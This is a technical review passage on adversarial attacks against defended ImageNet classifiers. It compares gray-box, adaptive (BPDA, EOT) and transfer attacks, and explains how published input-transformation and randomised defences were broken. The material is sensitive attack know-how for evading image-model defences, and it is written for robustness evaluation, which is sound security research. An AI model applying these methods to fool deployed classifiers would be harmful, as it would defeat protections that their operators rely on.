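The main test in these papers uses a gray-box attacker, who has the weights of an ordinary network but does not know the defence. Zhang and Gao call this gray-box, as do Das and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also call it gray-box in their final version, but used "white-box" in an earlier one. Prakash and colleagues introduce their attacks as white-box because the attacker can see the weights, but call them black-box in the caption of their comparison table because the attacker is unaware of the defence. Xie and colleagues use the term "vanilla attack". Liao and colleagues use "white-box", but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word under Carlini and Wagner's definitions.

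Grouping results by label therefore mixes very different experiments. Liao and colleagues report 75.2% under "white-box" attack, and Zhang and Gao report 1% for JPEG under the same label. In Zhang and Gao's test, the attacker knew about the compression.

A label such as "gray-box" may fit most rows of a table but not all of them. Das and colleagues list SHIELD and plain JPEG together under gray-box attacks. The attacker computed the images against the ordinary ResNet-50 that plain JPEG uses, but SHIELD uses four retrained copies whose weights the attacker did not have. For SHIELD, this was a black-box transfer test. Das and colleagues call the test with retrained networks black-box in their text and gray-box in a figure caption. Zhang and Gao's system has the same advantage, since the attacker lacked the weights of four of its five networks. Guo and colleagues had found that withholding retrained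 weights could raise a defence's score by 26 to 34 points.

### Why the crudest attack looks hardest to undo

Zhang and Gao ran all four attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 and then applied each defence to the resulting images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent on the ImageNet validation set, with FGSM and iterative FGSM budgets in steps of 1/255.

| Attack and budget | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Feature distillation | Total variance minimisation | Zhang and Gao's system |
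|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| FGSM, 2 | 17.5 | 41.1 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| FGSM, 4 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| FGSM, 8 | 13.2 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| Iterative FGSM, 2 | 15.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 68.0 |
| Iterative FGSM, 3 | 12.4 | 51.6 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| Iterative FGSM, 4 | 9.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepFool | 9.7 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
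| Carlini-Wagner | 9.3 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 |

JPEG compression raises accuracy on DeepFool images from 9.7% to 60.0%, close to the 60.5% it gives on clean images. On FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, it raises accuracy only from 13.2% to 21.1%. FGSM is the hardest attack for every defence in the table to undo, even though it takes only one step and, at equal budgets, fools the undefended network less often than iterative FGSM.

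The main reason is the size of the perturbations. Das and colleagues report an average L2 size of 0.0020 for DeepFool and 0.0025 for Carlini-Wagner. At ε = 4/255, the average is 0.0533 for iterative FGSM and 0.0597 for FGSM, which is about 30 times the DeepFool figure. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, so they leave the image just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back.

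Xie and colleagues found that enlarging attacked images from 330 to 331 pixels a side raised Inception-v3's accuracy under DeepFool from 2.6% to 99.4%. In another of their experiments, a random change of brightness raised accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%, but the same change raised accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 only from 33.2% to 34.9%.

Perturbation size doesn't fully explain why defences keep more accuracy under some attacks than others. At 4/255, the perturbations of FGSM and iterative FGSM differed in L2 size by only about 12% in Das and colleagues' test. But in Zhang and Gao's test at the same budget, JPEG compression left 29.4% accuracy under FGSM and 50.0% under iterative FGSM. Prakash and colleagues enlarged DeepFool's perturbations to 0.08, and pixel deflection still kept 88.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% under FGSM at 0.05. Xie and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks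 overfit to one network's parameters, so a small change in the input breaks them. Kurakin and colleagues' results with photographs are consistent with this.

Researchers disagree about whether to enlarge the minimum-norm attacks. Guo and colleagues scaled them up to match FGSM. Das and colleagues refused, because scaling would violate the criterion that these attacks optimise. Scaling does depart from DeepFool's original design, but an attacker who may change an image thirty times as much has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works on an undefended network. When Guo and colleagues equalised the sizes in their black-box tests, the four attacks did nearly the same damage. Without scaling, a high score under DeepFool mostly shows that the defence disturbs the image a little.

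A gray-box test ranks attacks by how well their perturbations survive a change the attacker did not expect. This ranking can be the reverse of the one found when the attacker targets the system under test. Xie and colleagues' results show how much the order depends on what the attacker knows. Against an attacker who ignored the defence's resizing, Inception-v3 scored 98.3% under DeepFool and 96.9% under Carlini-Wagner, so the two attacks seemed equally harmless. When the attacker could optimise over 21 patterns of resizing and padding, accuracy on 500 images fell to 81.3% under DeepFool and 62.9% under Carlini-Wagner. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

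Das and colleagues base their headline figures of 98% and 94% on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which they describe as among the "recent, strongest attacks". In a gray-box test at their natural size, however, these attacks are the easiest to undo. Zhang and Gao's system even scores higher under DeepFool (67.1%) than on clean images (66.5%). DeepFool moves each image away from whatever label the network gives it, so it may correct some labels that were already wrong.

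### When two rows can be compared

Two papers report very different results for JPEG compression under similar conditions. Das and colleagues and Zhang and Gao both tested it on the 50,000 validation images, using ResNet-v2-50 and attacks from the CleverHans software library. Under FGSM at 4/255, Das and colleagues report 48.0% accuracy at JPEG quality 70 and 46.7% at quality 80, while Zhang and Gao report 29.4% at quality 75. Their networks' accuracy on clean images also differs (75.6% and 65.4%), but even as a share of clean accuracy, the results are 62–63% and 45%. Something else in the set-up must differ, perhaps the way they prepared the images. A new defence tested in Das and colleagues' set-up could therefore appear 17 points better than JPEG only because it was compared with Zhang and Gao's JPEG score.

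Rerunning a rival defence avoids this problem, but the rerun may test a weaker version than the inventors intended. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that feature distillation, for example, has parameters that the user must choose by experiment. In Zhang and Gao's test, feature distillation lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points, where its inventors had claimed at most 1%. Its accuracy under DeepFool was 90% of the undefended network's clean accuracy, close to the original claim, but under FGSM at 8/255 it was 33%.

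Two rows of a table are comparable if they meet the following conditions:

- The attacker knows the same things in both cases. This includes the weights of every network that contributes to the prediction, so a retrained system and an unmodified one need separate attacks.
- Both systems classify the same images, and one formula produces both scores. If the base networks differ, the reader also needs each system's accuracy without an attack and each base network's accuracy without a defence.
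- The perturbations have the same size in the same unit. Das and colleagues' value of 0.0597 for FGSM at 4/255 is high for a normalised L2-dissimilarity on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and would fit a scale from −1 to 1 better. Their 0.06 may therefore be a smaller perturbation than the 0.06 of Guo and colleagues.
- The attack works properly on the undefended network. DeepFool should continue until the label changes, and on images that the network had first labelled correctly, Xie and colleagues' version left Inception-v3 with 0% accuracy. The version that Prakash and colleagues ran left ResNet-50 with 26.3%.
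- Both systems make equally many predictions per image, or the table states the cost. Voting over ten runs raised the accuracy of pixel deflection under DeepFool but not under iterative FGSM.
- Neither defence had more access to the test attacks beforehand. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on FGSM and iterative FGSM images, while JPEG involves no training on attacks.

The NIPS contest met more of these conditions than any of the tables above. Every defence faced the same 5,000 images, altered by the same 156 attacks, and the score was the share of correct labels. Liao and colleagues scored 0.953 and Xie and colleagues 0.924, while ensemble adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. An early version of SHIELD, without random block qualities or retrained networks, came 16th. However, the attackers probably knew more about some defences than others. The adversarially trained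 network was public, so contestants could download it and compute attacks directly against it, but they are unlikely to have had access to their rivals' finished entries.

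## What happens to these defences when the attacker takes them into account?

An attacker who knows about a defence can compute the attack through it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues did this to nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR conference. The papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The six included two ImageNet defences, the input transformations of Guo and colleagues and the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues.

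### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples that still exist, can arise by accident, as in networks trained on FGSM images. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes it unavoidable, and they called the result obfuscated gradients. They found three sources:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some operation in the defence has no gradient, or a wrong one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
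- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence draws random numbers at test time. A gradient computed for one draw can point in the wrong direction for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence feeds an image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is then a product of many factors, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, while fifty factors of 2 multiply to about 10¹⁵.

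Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable for the third source. The attacker writes the image as the output of a differentiable function that produces only images the defence does not change, then searches over that function's input. The ImageNet defences in the 2017 comparisons mostly rely on the other two sources.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence forwards. On the way back, a similar but differentiable function takes its place. If the transformation *g* returns nearly the same image, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. For an ordinary network *h* and a current image *x̂*, this gives

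∇ₓ*h*(*g*(*x*)) at *x̂* ≈ ∇ₓ*h*(*x*) at *g*(*x̂*)

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image and applies the step to the untransformed one.

The two-pixel classifier, whose score is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 2.5, shows how this works. A two-pixel version of JPEG would round the average of the two values and half their difference, and store both results. Suppose it rounds the average to the nearest 0.1. The difference stays at zero because both pixels change by the same amount.

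The image (0.5, 0.5) passes through the compression unchanged, with a score of 1. A gray-box attacker who ignores the compression lowers both pixels by 0.145, which brings the undefended classifier's score to −0.015. The compression then rounds the average from 0.355 to 0.4, which raises the score to 0.3 and restores the label "cat". An attacker who tries to differentiate through the rounding gets a gradient of zero, so the attack cannot start.

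With BPDA, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the compressed image and lowers both original pixels by 0.02 per step. The first two steps don't change the compressed image. The third brings the average to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, and the score falls to 0.3. The eighth brings it to 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, and the score falls to −0.4, so the defended system now outputs "dog". The perturbation's L-infinity size is 0.16, compared with the 0.143 needed to fool the bare classifier.

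The identity function approximates rounding well because rounding produces a staircase, which is flat on each stair but changes as much as the input over several stairs. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, over which the errors tend to average out. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass must still use the real defence. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes against two of the defences they tested, the attack either failed or was many times less effective.

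The identity is a poor approximation of a transformation that moves pixels, such as cropping, because it assigns the gradient to the wrong pixels. The attacker then needs a different approximation, or the exact gradient if one exists.

### EOT: an average over random draws

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. The attacker raises the expected loss over all the transformations *t* that the defence might draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a sample of *n* draws gives an estimate:

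∇ₓE[*L*(*h*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)] = E[∇ₓ*L*(*h*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)] ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇ₓ*L*(*h*(*t*ᵢ(*x*)), *y*)

Suppose a random crop shows the two-pixel classifier only one of the pixels, enlarged to fill both places. The score is 7*x*₁ − 2.5 for one crop and 7*x*₂ − 2.5 for the other, with gradients (7, 0) and (0, 7). An attacker who prepared for only one crop would lower one pixel, and the system would still output "cat" half the time. The average gradient is (3.5, 3.5), so an EOT step lowers both pixels. After eight steps of 0.02, both are at 0.34 and the score is −0.12 for either crop.

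Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker combines the methods for handling these two properties. The attacker runs the defence forwards with several random draws, replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on each backward pass, and averages the resulting gradients.

### The re-tests of 2018

Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks with randomly chosen labels on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, against a standard Inception-v3 with 78.0% accuracy. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. Even the best transformation had 0% accuracy under attack, and every image received the attacker's chosen label. The perturbations had a normalised size of 0.01, about a sixth of the 0.06 in Guo and colleagues'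 main tables.

Athalye and Carlini (2018) then tested pixel deflection and the guided denoiser, using the original code and trained networks, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. In the table, the originally reported figures for resizing and pixel deflection count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy under attack | Adaptive attack | Budget | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
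|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | over 60% for the strongest | BPDA, EOT or both | normalised L2, 0.01 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% under the inventors' strongest attack | EOT | L-infinity, 0.031 | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | 81.5–98.0%, depending on the attack | PGD with BPDA | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | 75.2% at 4/255 | PGD through the denoiser | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0% |

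The guided denoiser gives the cleanest comparison. It is an ordinary differentiable, deterministic network, so the attacker needed neither BPDA nor EOT. Liao and colleagues had tested it with FGSM and iterative FGSM, and the later attack used PGD, which differs little from iterative FGSM. The main change was that the attacker computed the gradient through the denoiser as well as the classifier. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 0% at the same budget, and a targeted version of the attack succeeded on every image.

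Pixel deflection replaces only 100 of an image's 50,176 pixels and then filters the result, so its output stays close to its input, as BPDA requires. Athalye and Carlini's targeted attacks on it succeeded 97% of the time, even though they counted a success only if the system returned the chosen label nine times out of ten.

Athalye and colleagues found that Xie and colleagues' 21-pattern attack had overfitted to those patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples new patterns at every step, so it doesn't need to cover all 12,528 possible patterns, which Xie and colleagues had thought were too many to attack. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

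In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report that the original attack on random resizing used 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, or 30,000 gradients. They reran it with one draw per step and reached 100% success after 200 gradients. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, they reached 99.0% success with 1,000 gradients and a smaller step size. They describe these runs as untargeted, an easier task than Athalye and colleagues faced.

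Randomness of this kind hardly slows the attacker down. One draw per step can be enough because successive steps average over the draws. In the two-pixel crop example, single draws lower one pixel at a time. If the budget stops either pixel from going below 0.34, both reach that value after about 19 steps on average, with one gradient per step. EOT with both crops takes eight steps of two gradients each, or 16 in total.

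Two groups promoting their own defences obtained similar results for older ones. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) ran BPDA for 50 rounds against SHIELD, JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total variance minimisation and pixel deflection, and accuracy fell below 5% for all five. Zhang and Gao report accuracies of 1% for JPEG, 2% for feature distillation and 0% for total variance minimisation. Feature distillation did better in Qiu and colleagues' tests, with about 40% accuracy after 50 rounds, though they list it at 10% in their final comparison.

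In their 2018 re-test of the input transformations, Athalye and colleagues attacked the transformations one at a time on a standard network. They did not test the networks retrained on transformed images or the combination of three transformations, which gave Guo and colleagues their best scores. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined defences were usually not much stronger than their strongest component. A white-box attacker also has the retrained weights, so retraining alone wouldn't restore the protection that the missing gradient gave. The combination is therefore unlikely to have held up, but this re-test doesn't measure it.

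### Does it help to keep the defence secret?

Defenders can reply that these attacks assume too much, since a real attacker may not know that an image will be transformed. This reply is most convincing for quilting. Athalye and colleagues note, after correspondence with the defence's inventors, that it may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process.

Quilting's database of clean patches could serve as a legitimate secret. A defender could build it from private photographs and replace it if it leaked, which would meet the first of the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. It is less clear whether the database meets the second, that an attacker can't extract the secret by sending queries. Attackers might not need the exact database, since an attack averaged over several databases they built themselves might work on the real one.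 The footnote mentions the possibility but gives no measurement.

The case for hiding the whole defence is much weaker. Carlini and Wagner introduced the "oblivious" attacker, who is unaware of the defence, as an extremely weak opponent to show that some defences failed even then. Athalye and Carlini object to treating success against this attacker as an achievement. They write that many published defences already manage it, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. Even a black-box attacker may know which type of defence is in use and lack only its parameters. Qiu and colleagues, who were defending their own method, accepted this view and left the gray-box attacker out of their tests.

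An attacker who suspects that a system transforms its inputs, but doesn't know how, can also adapt with little extra effort by including JPEG compression, resizing and cropping among the random draws of an expectation over transformation (EOT) attack. The resulting image may need a larger perturbation, but the attacker doesn't have to guess which transformation the system uses.

Defenders can also argue that a transformation is useful as one part of a larger defence. Das and colleagues did not expect SHIELD to stop all future attacks, and they recommend it as one layer among several. Layers help when an attacker has to defeat each one separately, but with image transformations the attacker can often compute one gradient through all the layers together. A hidden transformation can still stop someone who reuses ready-made adversarial images. A gray-box score measures that benefit, but it doesn't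 measure whether the system would withstand an attacker who tries something else after the first failure.

### Two later claims of survival

Zhang and Gao report that their system of five networks keeps 60% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 78% on clean images. They used Inception-v4 and 1,000 steps. They argue that an attacker using BPDA has to find one differentiable function that approximates all five of the system's compression settings, which they consider extremely difficult if not impossible.

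BPDA doesn't require a single function. Let *g*₁ to *g*₅ be the five compression settings and *h*₁ to *h*₅ the networks behind them. The attacker can use a separate stand-in for each and average the gradients:

(1/5) Σᵢ ∇ₓ*L*(*h*ᵢ(*x*), *y*) at *x* = *g*ᵢ(*x̂*)

This takes five gradients per step instead of one. Zhang and Gao do not report such a joint attack. They give the number of steps and the step size of their attack, but not the perturbation budget. Other results in their paper also make the 60% hard to accept as a robust accuracy. A single network trained by their method keeps 28–31% under PGD at 4/255. In their gray-box test, the full system keeps only 28.2% under FGSM at 8/255, although that attacker knows less and takes a single step. These tests used other networks or budgets, so they don't contradict the 60% outright.

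Qiu and colleagues designed their defence to resist BPDA and EOT. They first apply feature distillation, which an attacker can't differentiate, and then a random distortion that stretches or squeezes the image cell by cell along a grid. The distortion makes the output differ greatly from the input, so the identity function is a poor approximation of the defence. By their measure, pixel deflection changes an image by 0.015 and total variance minimisation by 0.034, while their combination changes it by 0.194. They report 58% accuracy and a targeted attack success rate of 7% under BPDA with EOT.

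The test used 100 images that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, so sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. All the attacks were targeted. Untargeted attacks could well have reduced accuracy further, because any wrong label counts as success. However, the attacker was allowed a large RMS distortion of up to 0.05, or nearly 13/255.

Qiu and colleagues treat the identity function as the only substitute that BPDA can use. But once the random grid is fixed, stretching or squeezing an image normally has an exact gradient, because each output pixel is a blend of input pixels. An attacker could use that gradient for the distortion, substitute the identity function only for the compression, and average over random grids. Qiu and colleagues don't report this attack, but they recommend that future attackers take the compression into account as well.

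They did try a cruder attack, in which EOT targets the random distortion and ignores the compression, and the attacker keeps testing images until one also survives compression. After 50 rounds, accuracy and the targeted success rate were both 40%. After 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours, accuracy was 8% and the success rate was 90%. Their abstract claims that the defence keeps the strongest attacks below 7% even after dozens of GPU hours, but this doesn't cover the most successful attack they tried.

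Qiu and colleagues consider 10,000 rounds impractical and show that repeating the compression increases the number of rounds an attack needs. With one pass of feature distillation, the attack needs 59 rounds to succeed on half of the images, and with two passes it needs 538. With three, it hadn't reached half after 10,000. These figures measure how long a deliberately inefficient attack takes. It is more telling that an attack which ignores part of the defence did far better than their BPDA attack, which was supposed to include all of it, so the BPDA attack must have been using a poor gradient.

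Both survival figures come from the inventors' own tests. One test left out the joint attack and the other left out the mixed attack, so neither figure is good evidence of robustness.

### More randomness

Other defenders responded to EOT by adding many more random transformations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019, as one such response. BaRT has ten groups of transformations, including noise, blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression. It applies several of them, choosing which ones, their order and their settings at random. Using five of the ten groups gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possible sequences, before counting different settings.

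Raff and colleagues did consider adaptive attackers. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, they tested FGSM, PGD and a combination of EOT and BPDA. Their BPDA attack replaced each transformation with a small neural network trained to imitate its output. They claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences on ImageNet.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT because its inventors could explain the details but not release the code. They tested their version on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at an L-infinity budget of 16/255. All the attacks below used EOT and 40 steps of PGD, and differed only in how they obtained gradients.

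| Gradients used by the attacker | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact for every transformation | not applicable | 26.1% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than the identity, although they were meant to improve on it. Sitawarin and colleagues give several likely reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-by-224 image. The stand-ins were trained on untransformed images, but in the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. One bad stand-in in a sequence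 can also make the whole gradient inaccurate.

To give the approach its best chance, Sitawarin and colleagues then used only differentiable transformations and tuned them for robustness with an automated search. The standard EOT attack left this system with 70.8% accuracy. Their own attack, which borrows from work on transfer attacks and uses a better loss and optimiser, left 6.3%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The attack budget is four times the usual ImageNet value of 4/255, so the 6.3% isn't comparable with the 0% accuracies from 2018. The gap between the two attacks shows that EOT can overstate accuracy by more than 60 points, even with exact gradients.

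Gao and colleagues explain why adding randomness is not a promising defence in general. A defender wants the network to give an image the same label whichever random transformation the image undergoes, since clean accuracy suffers otherwise. But if the label never changes with the transformation, the transformation can't change the label of an attacked image, so the defence has no effect.

They prove this trade-off for a simple case in which each image is a single number. The numbers in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign, and the attacker may move each number by *ε*. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of *σ*. For *ε* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, their formulas give the following values.

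| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift seems to help when judged by the last column, the robustness measure Gao and colleagues use. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restore the clean accuracy but remove that gain. The defence never helped on the middle column's measure, because it lost more correct answers on clean images than it saved under attack.

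On real images, Gao and colleagues also found that robustness fell when they fine-tuned a network on its defence's output. The retraining in the 2017 comparison raised accuracy against attackers who left out the transformation, but a network that copes better with transformed images may be an easier target for an attacker who includes it. In slides on this work, Gao concedes that random defences still make black-box attacks harder, but does not consider these defences promising.

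Gao and colleagues place purification by diffusion models in the same class. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one in a random process that cleans an image before classification. By their argument, DiffPure faces the same trade-off, though grouping it with these defences doesn't measure its accuracy under attack.

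Earlier defences that cleaned images with generative models had mixed results against attacks designed for them. PixelDefend's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with BPDA. They also showed that adversarial examples for Defense-GAN exist even among the images its generator can produce. But the defence doesn't reproduce such images exactly, so their practical attack still left it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. A defence that uses a diffusion model combines random draws with a long chain of computations, so a high score can reflect gradient masking from either source. To judge such a score on ImageNet, a reader needs to know how many draws the attacker averaged and whether the gradient passed through the entire chain.

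### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The team selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea and not because of how the attacks turned out. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what had been claimed. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

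Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. In their own tests, the inventors had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs, and their attacks were more complicated than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues started with plain gradient descent on the entire defence and added complications only when that failed.

A common fault was in the loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If five networks vote and the attacker maximises their average loss, the attacker can raise that average by making one network extremely wrong while the other four stay right, which doesn't change the vote. Changing the optimiser can't fix this attack because the objective is wrong.

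Many researchers also claimed that their defence would be stronger when combined with adversarial training, the approach that has held up best. Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone. If the defence prevents the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

They accept that some version of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Tests by Sitawarin and colleagues support this for fixed attack programs. AutoAttack, one such program, left their tuned defence with 85.5% accuracy even when they added EOT, while the attack designed for that defence left it with 6.3%. Such tests don't show whether a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack could automate the process.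 In 2020, no language model could do that reliably.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, and with them a faulty attack:

- **A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.** An iterative white-box attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck. The gray-box results for total variance minimisation showed the same pattern, but there the reason was that neither attack took the defence into account.
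- **A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.** Thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. BPDA then reduced it to 30%.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.** Any classifier should fail completely if the attacker can replace the whole image.
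- **Random search succeeds where the gradient fails.** If 100,000 random perturbations within the budget include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.** The flat accuracy curve for quilting in the gray-box test is an example.

The later re-tests suggest a more general check, which is to compare attacks when we know which should be stronger. An attack that ignored feature distillation beat one that included it, replacing a defence with the identity function worked better than replacing it with a trained stand-in, and AutoAttack did less damage than a plain EOT attack. Each reversal was a reason to distrust the weaker attack's result, even before anyone found a better attack.

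A defence can pass such checks and still owe part of its score to a weak attack. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, examined four random defences whose inventors had already tested them with EOT, and two that use no random numbers. In all six, the loss rises and falls sharply over short distances, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surroundings. EOT averages over the defence's random draws at a single image, which doesn't smooth out this roughness. Eustratiadis and colleagues add small random noise to the current image several times and average the gradients at those neighbouring points:

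(1/*m*) Σᵢ ∇ₓ*L*(*h*(*x̂* + *η*ᵢ), *y*), where each *η*ᵢ is random noise

On Imagenette, 100 steps of PGD left the six defences with 41–57% accuracy. Smoothing the attack lowered this to 22–39% with the same number of steps. The smoothed attack computes more gradients per step, so part of the difference may come from the extra computation. Either way, the defences are less robust within the perturbation budget than plain PGD suggested, because the additional adversarial examples exist regardless of how much computation it takes to find them.

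## How much does a black-box result say about robustness?

The adaptive attacks of 2018 needed the network's weights. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep those private, so an attacker must either transfer images from a source network or send queries. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer the more realistic threat, because an operator can cap queries, while a transferred image needs only one attempt. Defences usually score higher in black-box tests than in white-box ones. Part of the black-box score may be due to the defence, and part to the attacker having optimised the images for a different network.

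### Why some perturbations transfer

If the source network is the two-pixel classifier with the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 2.5, and the tested network has learned slightly different weights that give the score 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 2.5, the image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1 on both. DeepFool's perturbation for the source, (−0.12, −0.16), brings the source's score to zero but lowers the tested network's score by only 4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.96. Even after DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by its final factor of 1.02, the tested network still outputs "cat", with a score of 0.02. FGSM with *ε* = 0.15 lowers both scores by 1.05 and fools both networks.

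If two linear classifiers have boundaries equally far from the image, the shortest perturbation that reaches one boundary covers only a fraction of the distance to the other. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 0.96 here. If it were 0.5, the attacker would have to double the perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner transfer worst unless the attacker enlarges their perturbations, which are barely long enough to fool the model they were computed on. FGSM has an advantage in this example, even at the smallest budget that works, because the two classifiers' weights have the same signs and differ only in size.

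*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) argues that many defended networks resist transferred adversarial images because they rely on different parts of the picture than ordinary networks do. Two ordinary networks trained on the same photographs presumably rely on similar parts, which would explain why adversarial images transfer between them.

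In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how well attacks transfer between ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. They trained two Inception v3 networks from different random starting weights, attacked one, and tested the resulting images on the other and on an Inception v4. The last two columns count only images that the source network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

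| Attack | Error on the source | Error on the second Inception v3 | Successful images that also fool the second Inception v3 | Successful images that also fool Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% | 47% |
| Iterative FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% | 9% |

The attack that was best at fooling the source network transferred worst. An Inception v3 already mislabels about 22% of clean images, so the least-likely-class attack added only about ten points to the second network's error. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights. They recommended one-step attacks for black-box use and saw the poor transfer of iterative attacks as indirect protection.

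In their results, FGSM's advantage over iterative FGSM depends on the measure. An attacker who first discards images that fail to fool the source does better with FGSM (56% against 46%), but one who sends every image gets nearly the same error from both. They also found that doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but raised the number that transferred by more than 20%.

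### The missing control

Guo and colleagues tested only defended networks on their transferred images, so their black-box accuracies of 64–72% have no undefended baseline. Quilting reached about 65%, which would be a gain of about 45 points if a second ResNet-50 with no transformation had labelled 20% of the same images correctly, but no gain if that network had labelled 65% correctly.

Zhang and Gao did include an undefended network. They computed adversarial images against a ResNet-v2-101 and tested them on a ResNet-v2-50, with and without JPEG compression at quality 75. Their table covers FGSM, iterative FGSM and two attacks designed to transfer between models (input diversity and translation invariance). Accuracies are in per cent, perturbation budgets are in steps of 1/255, and the last column is a calculated difference.

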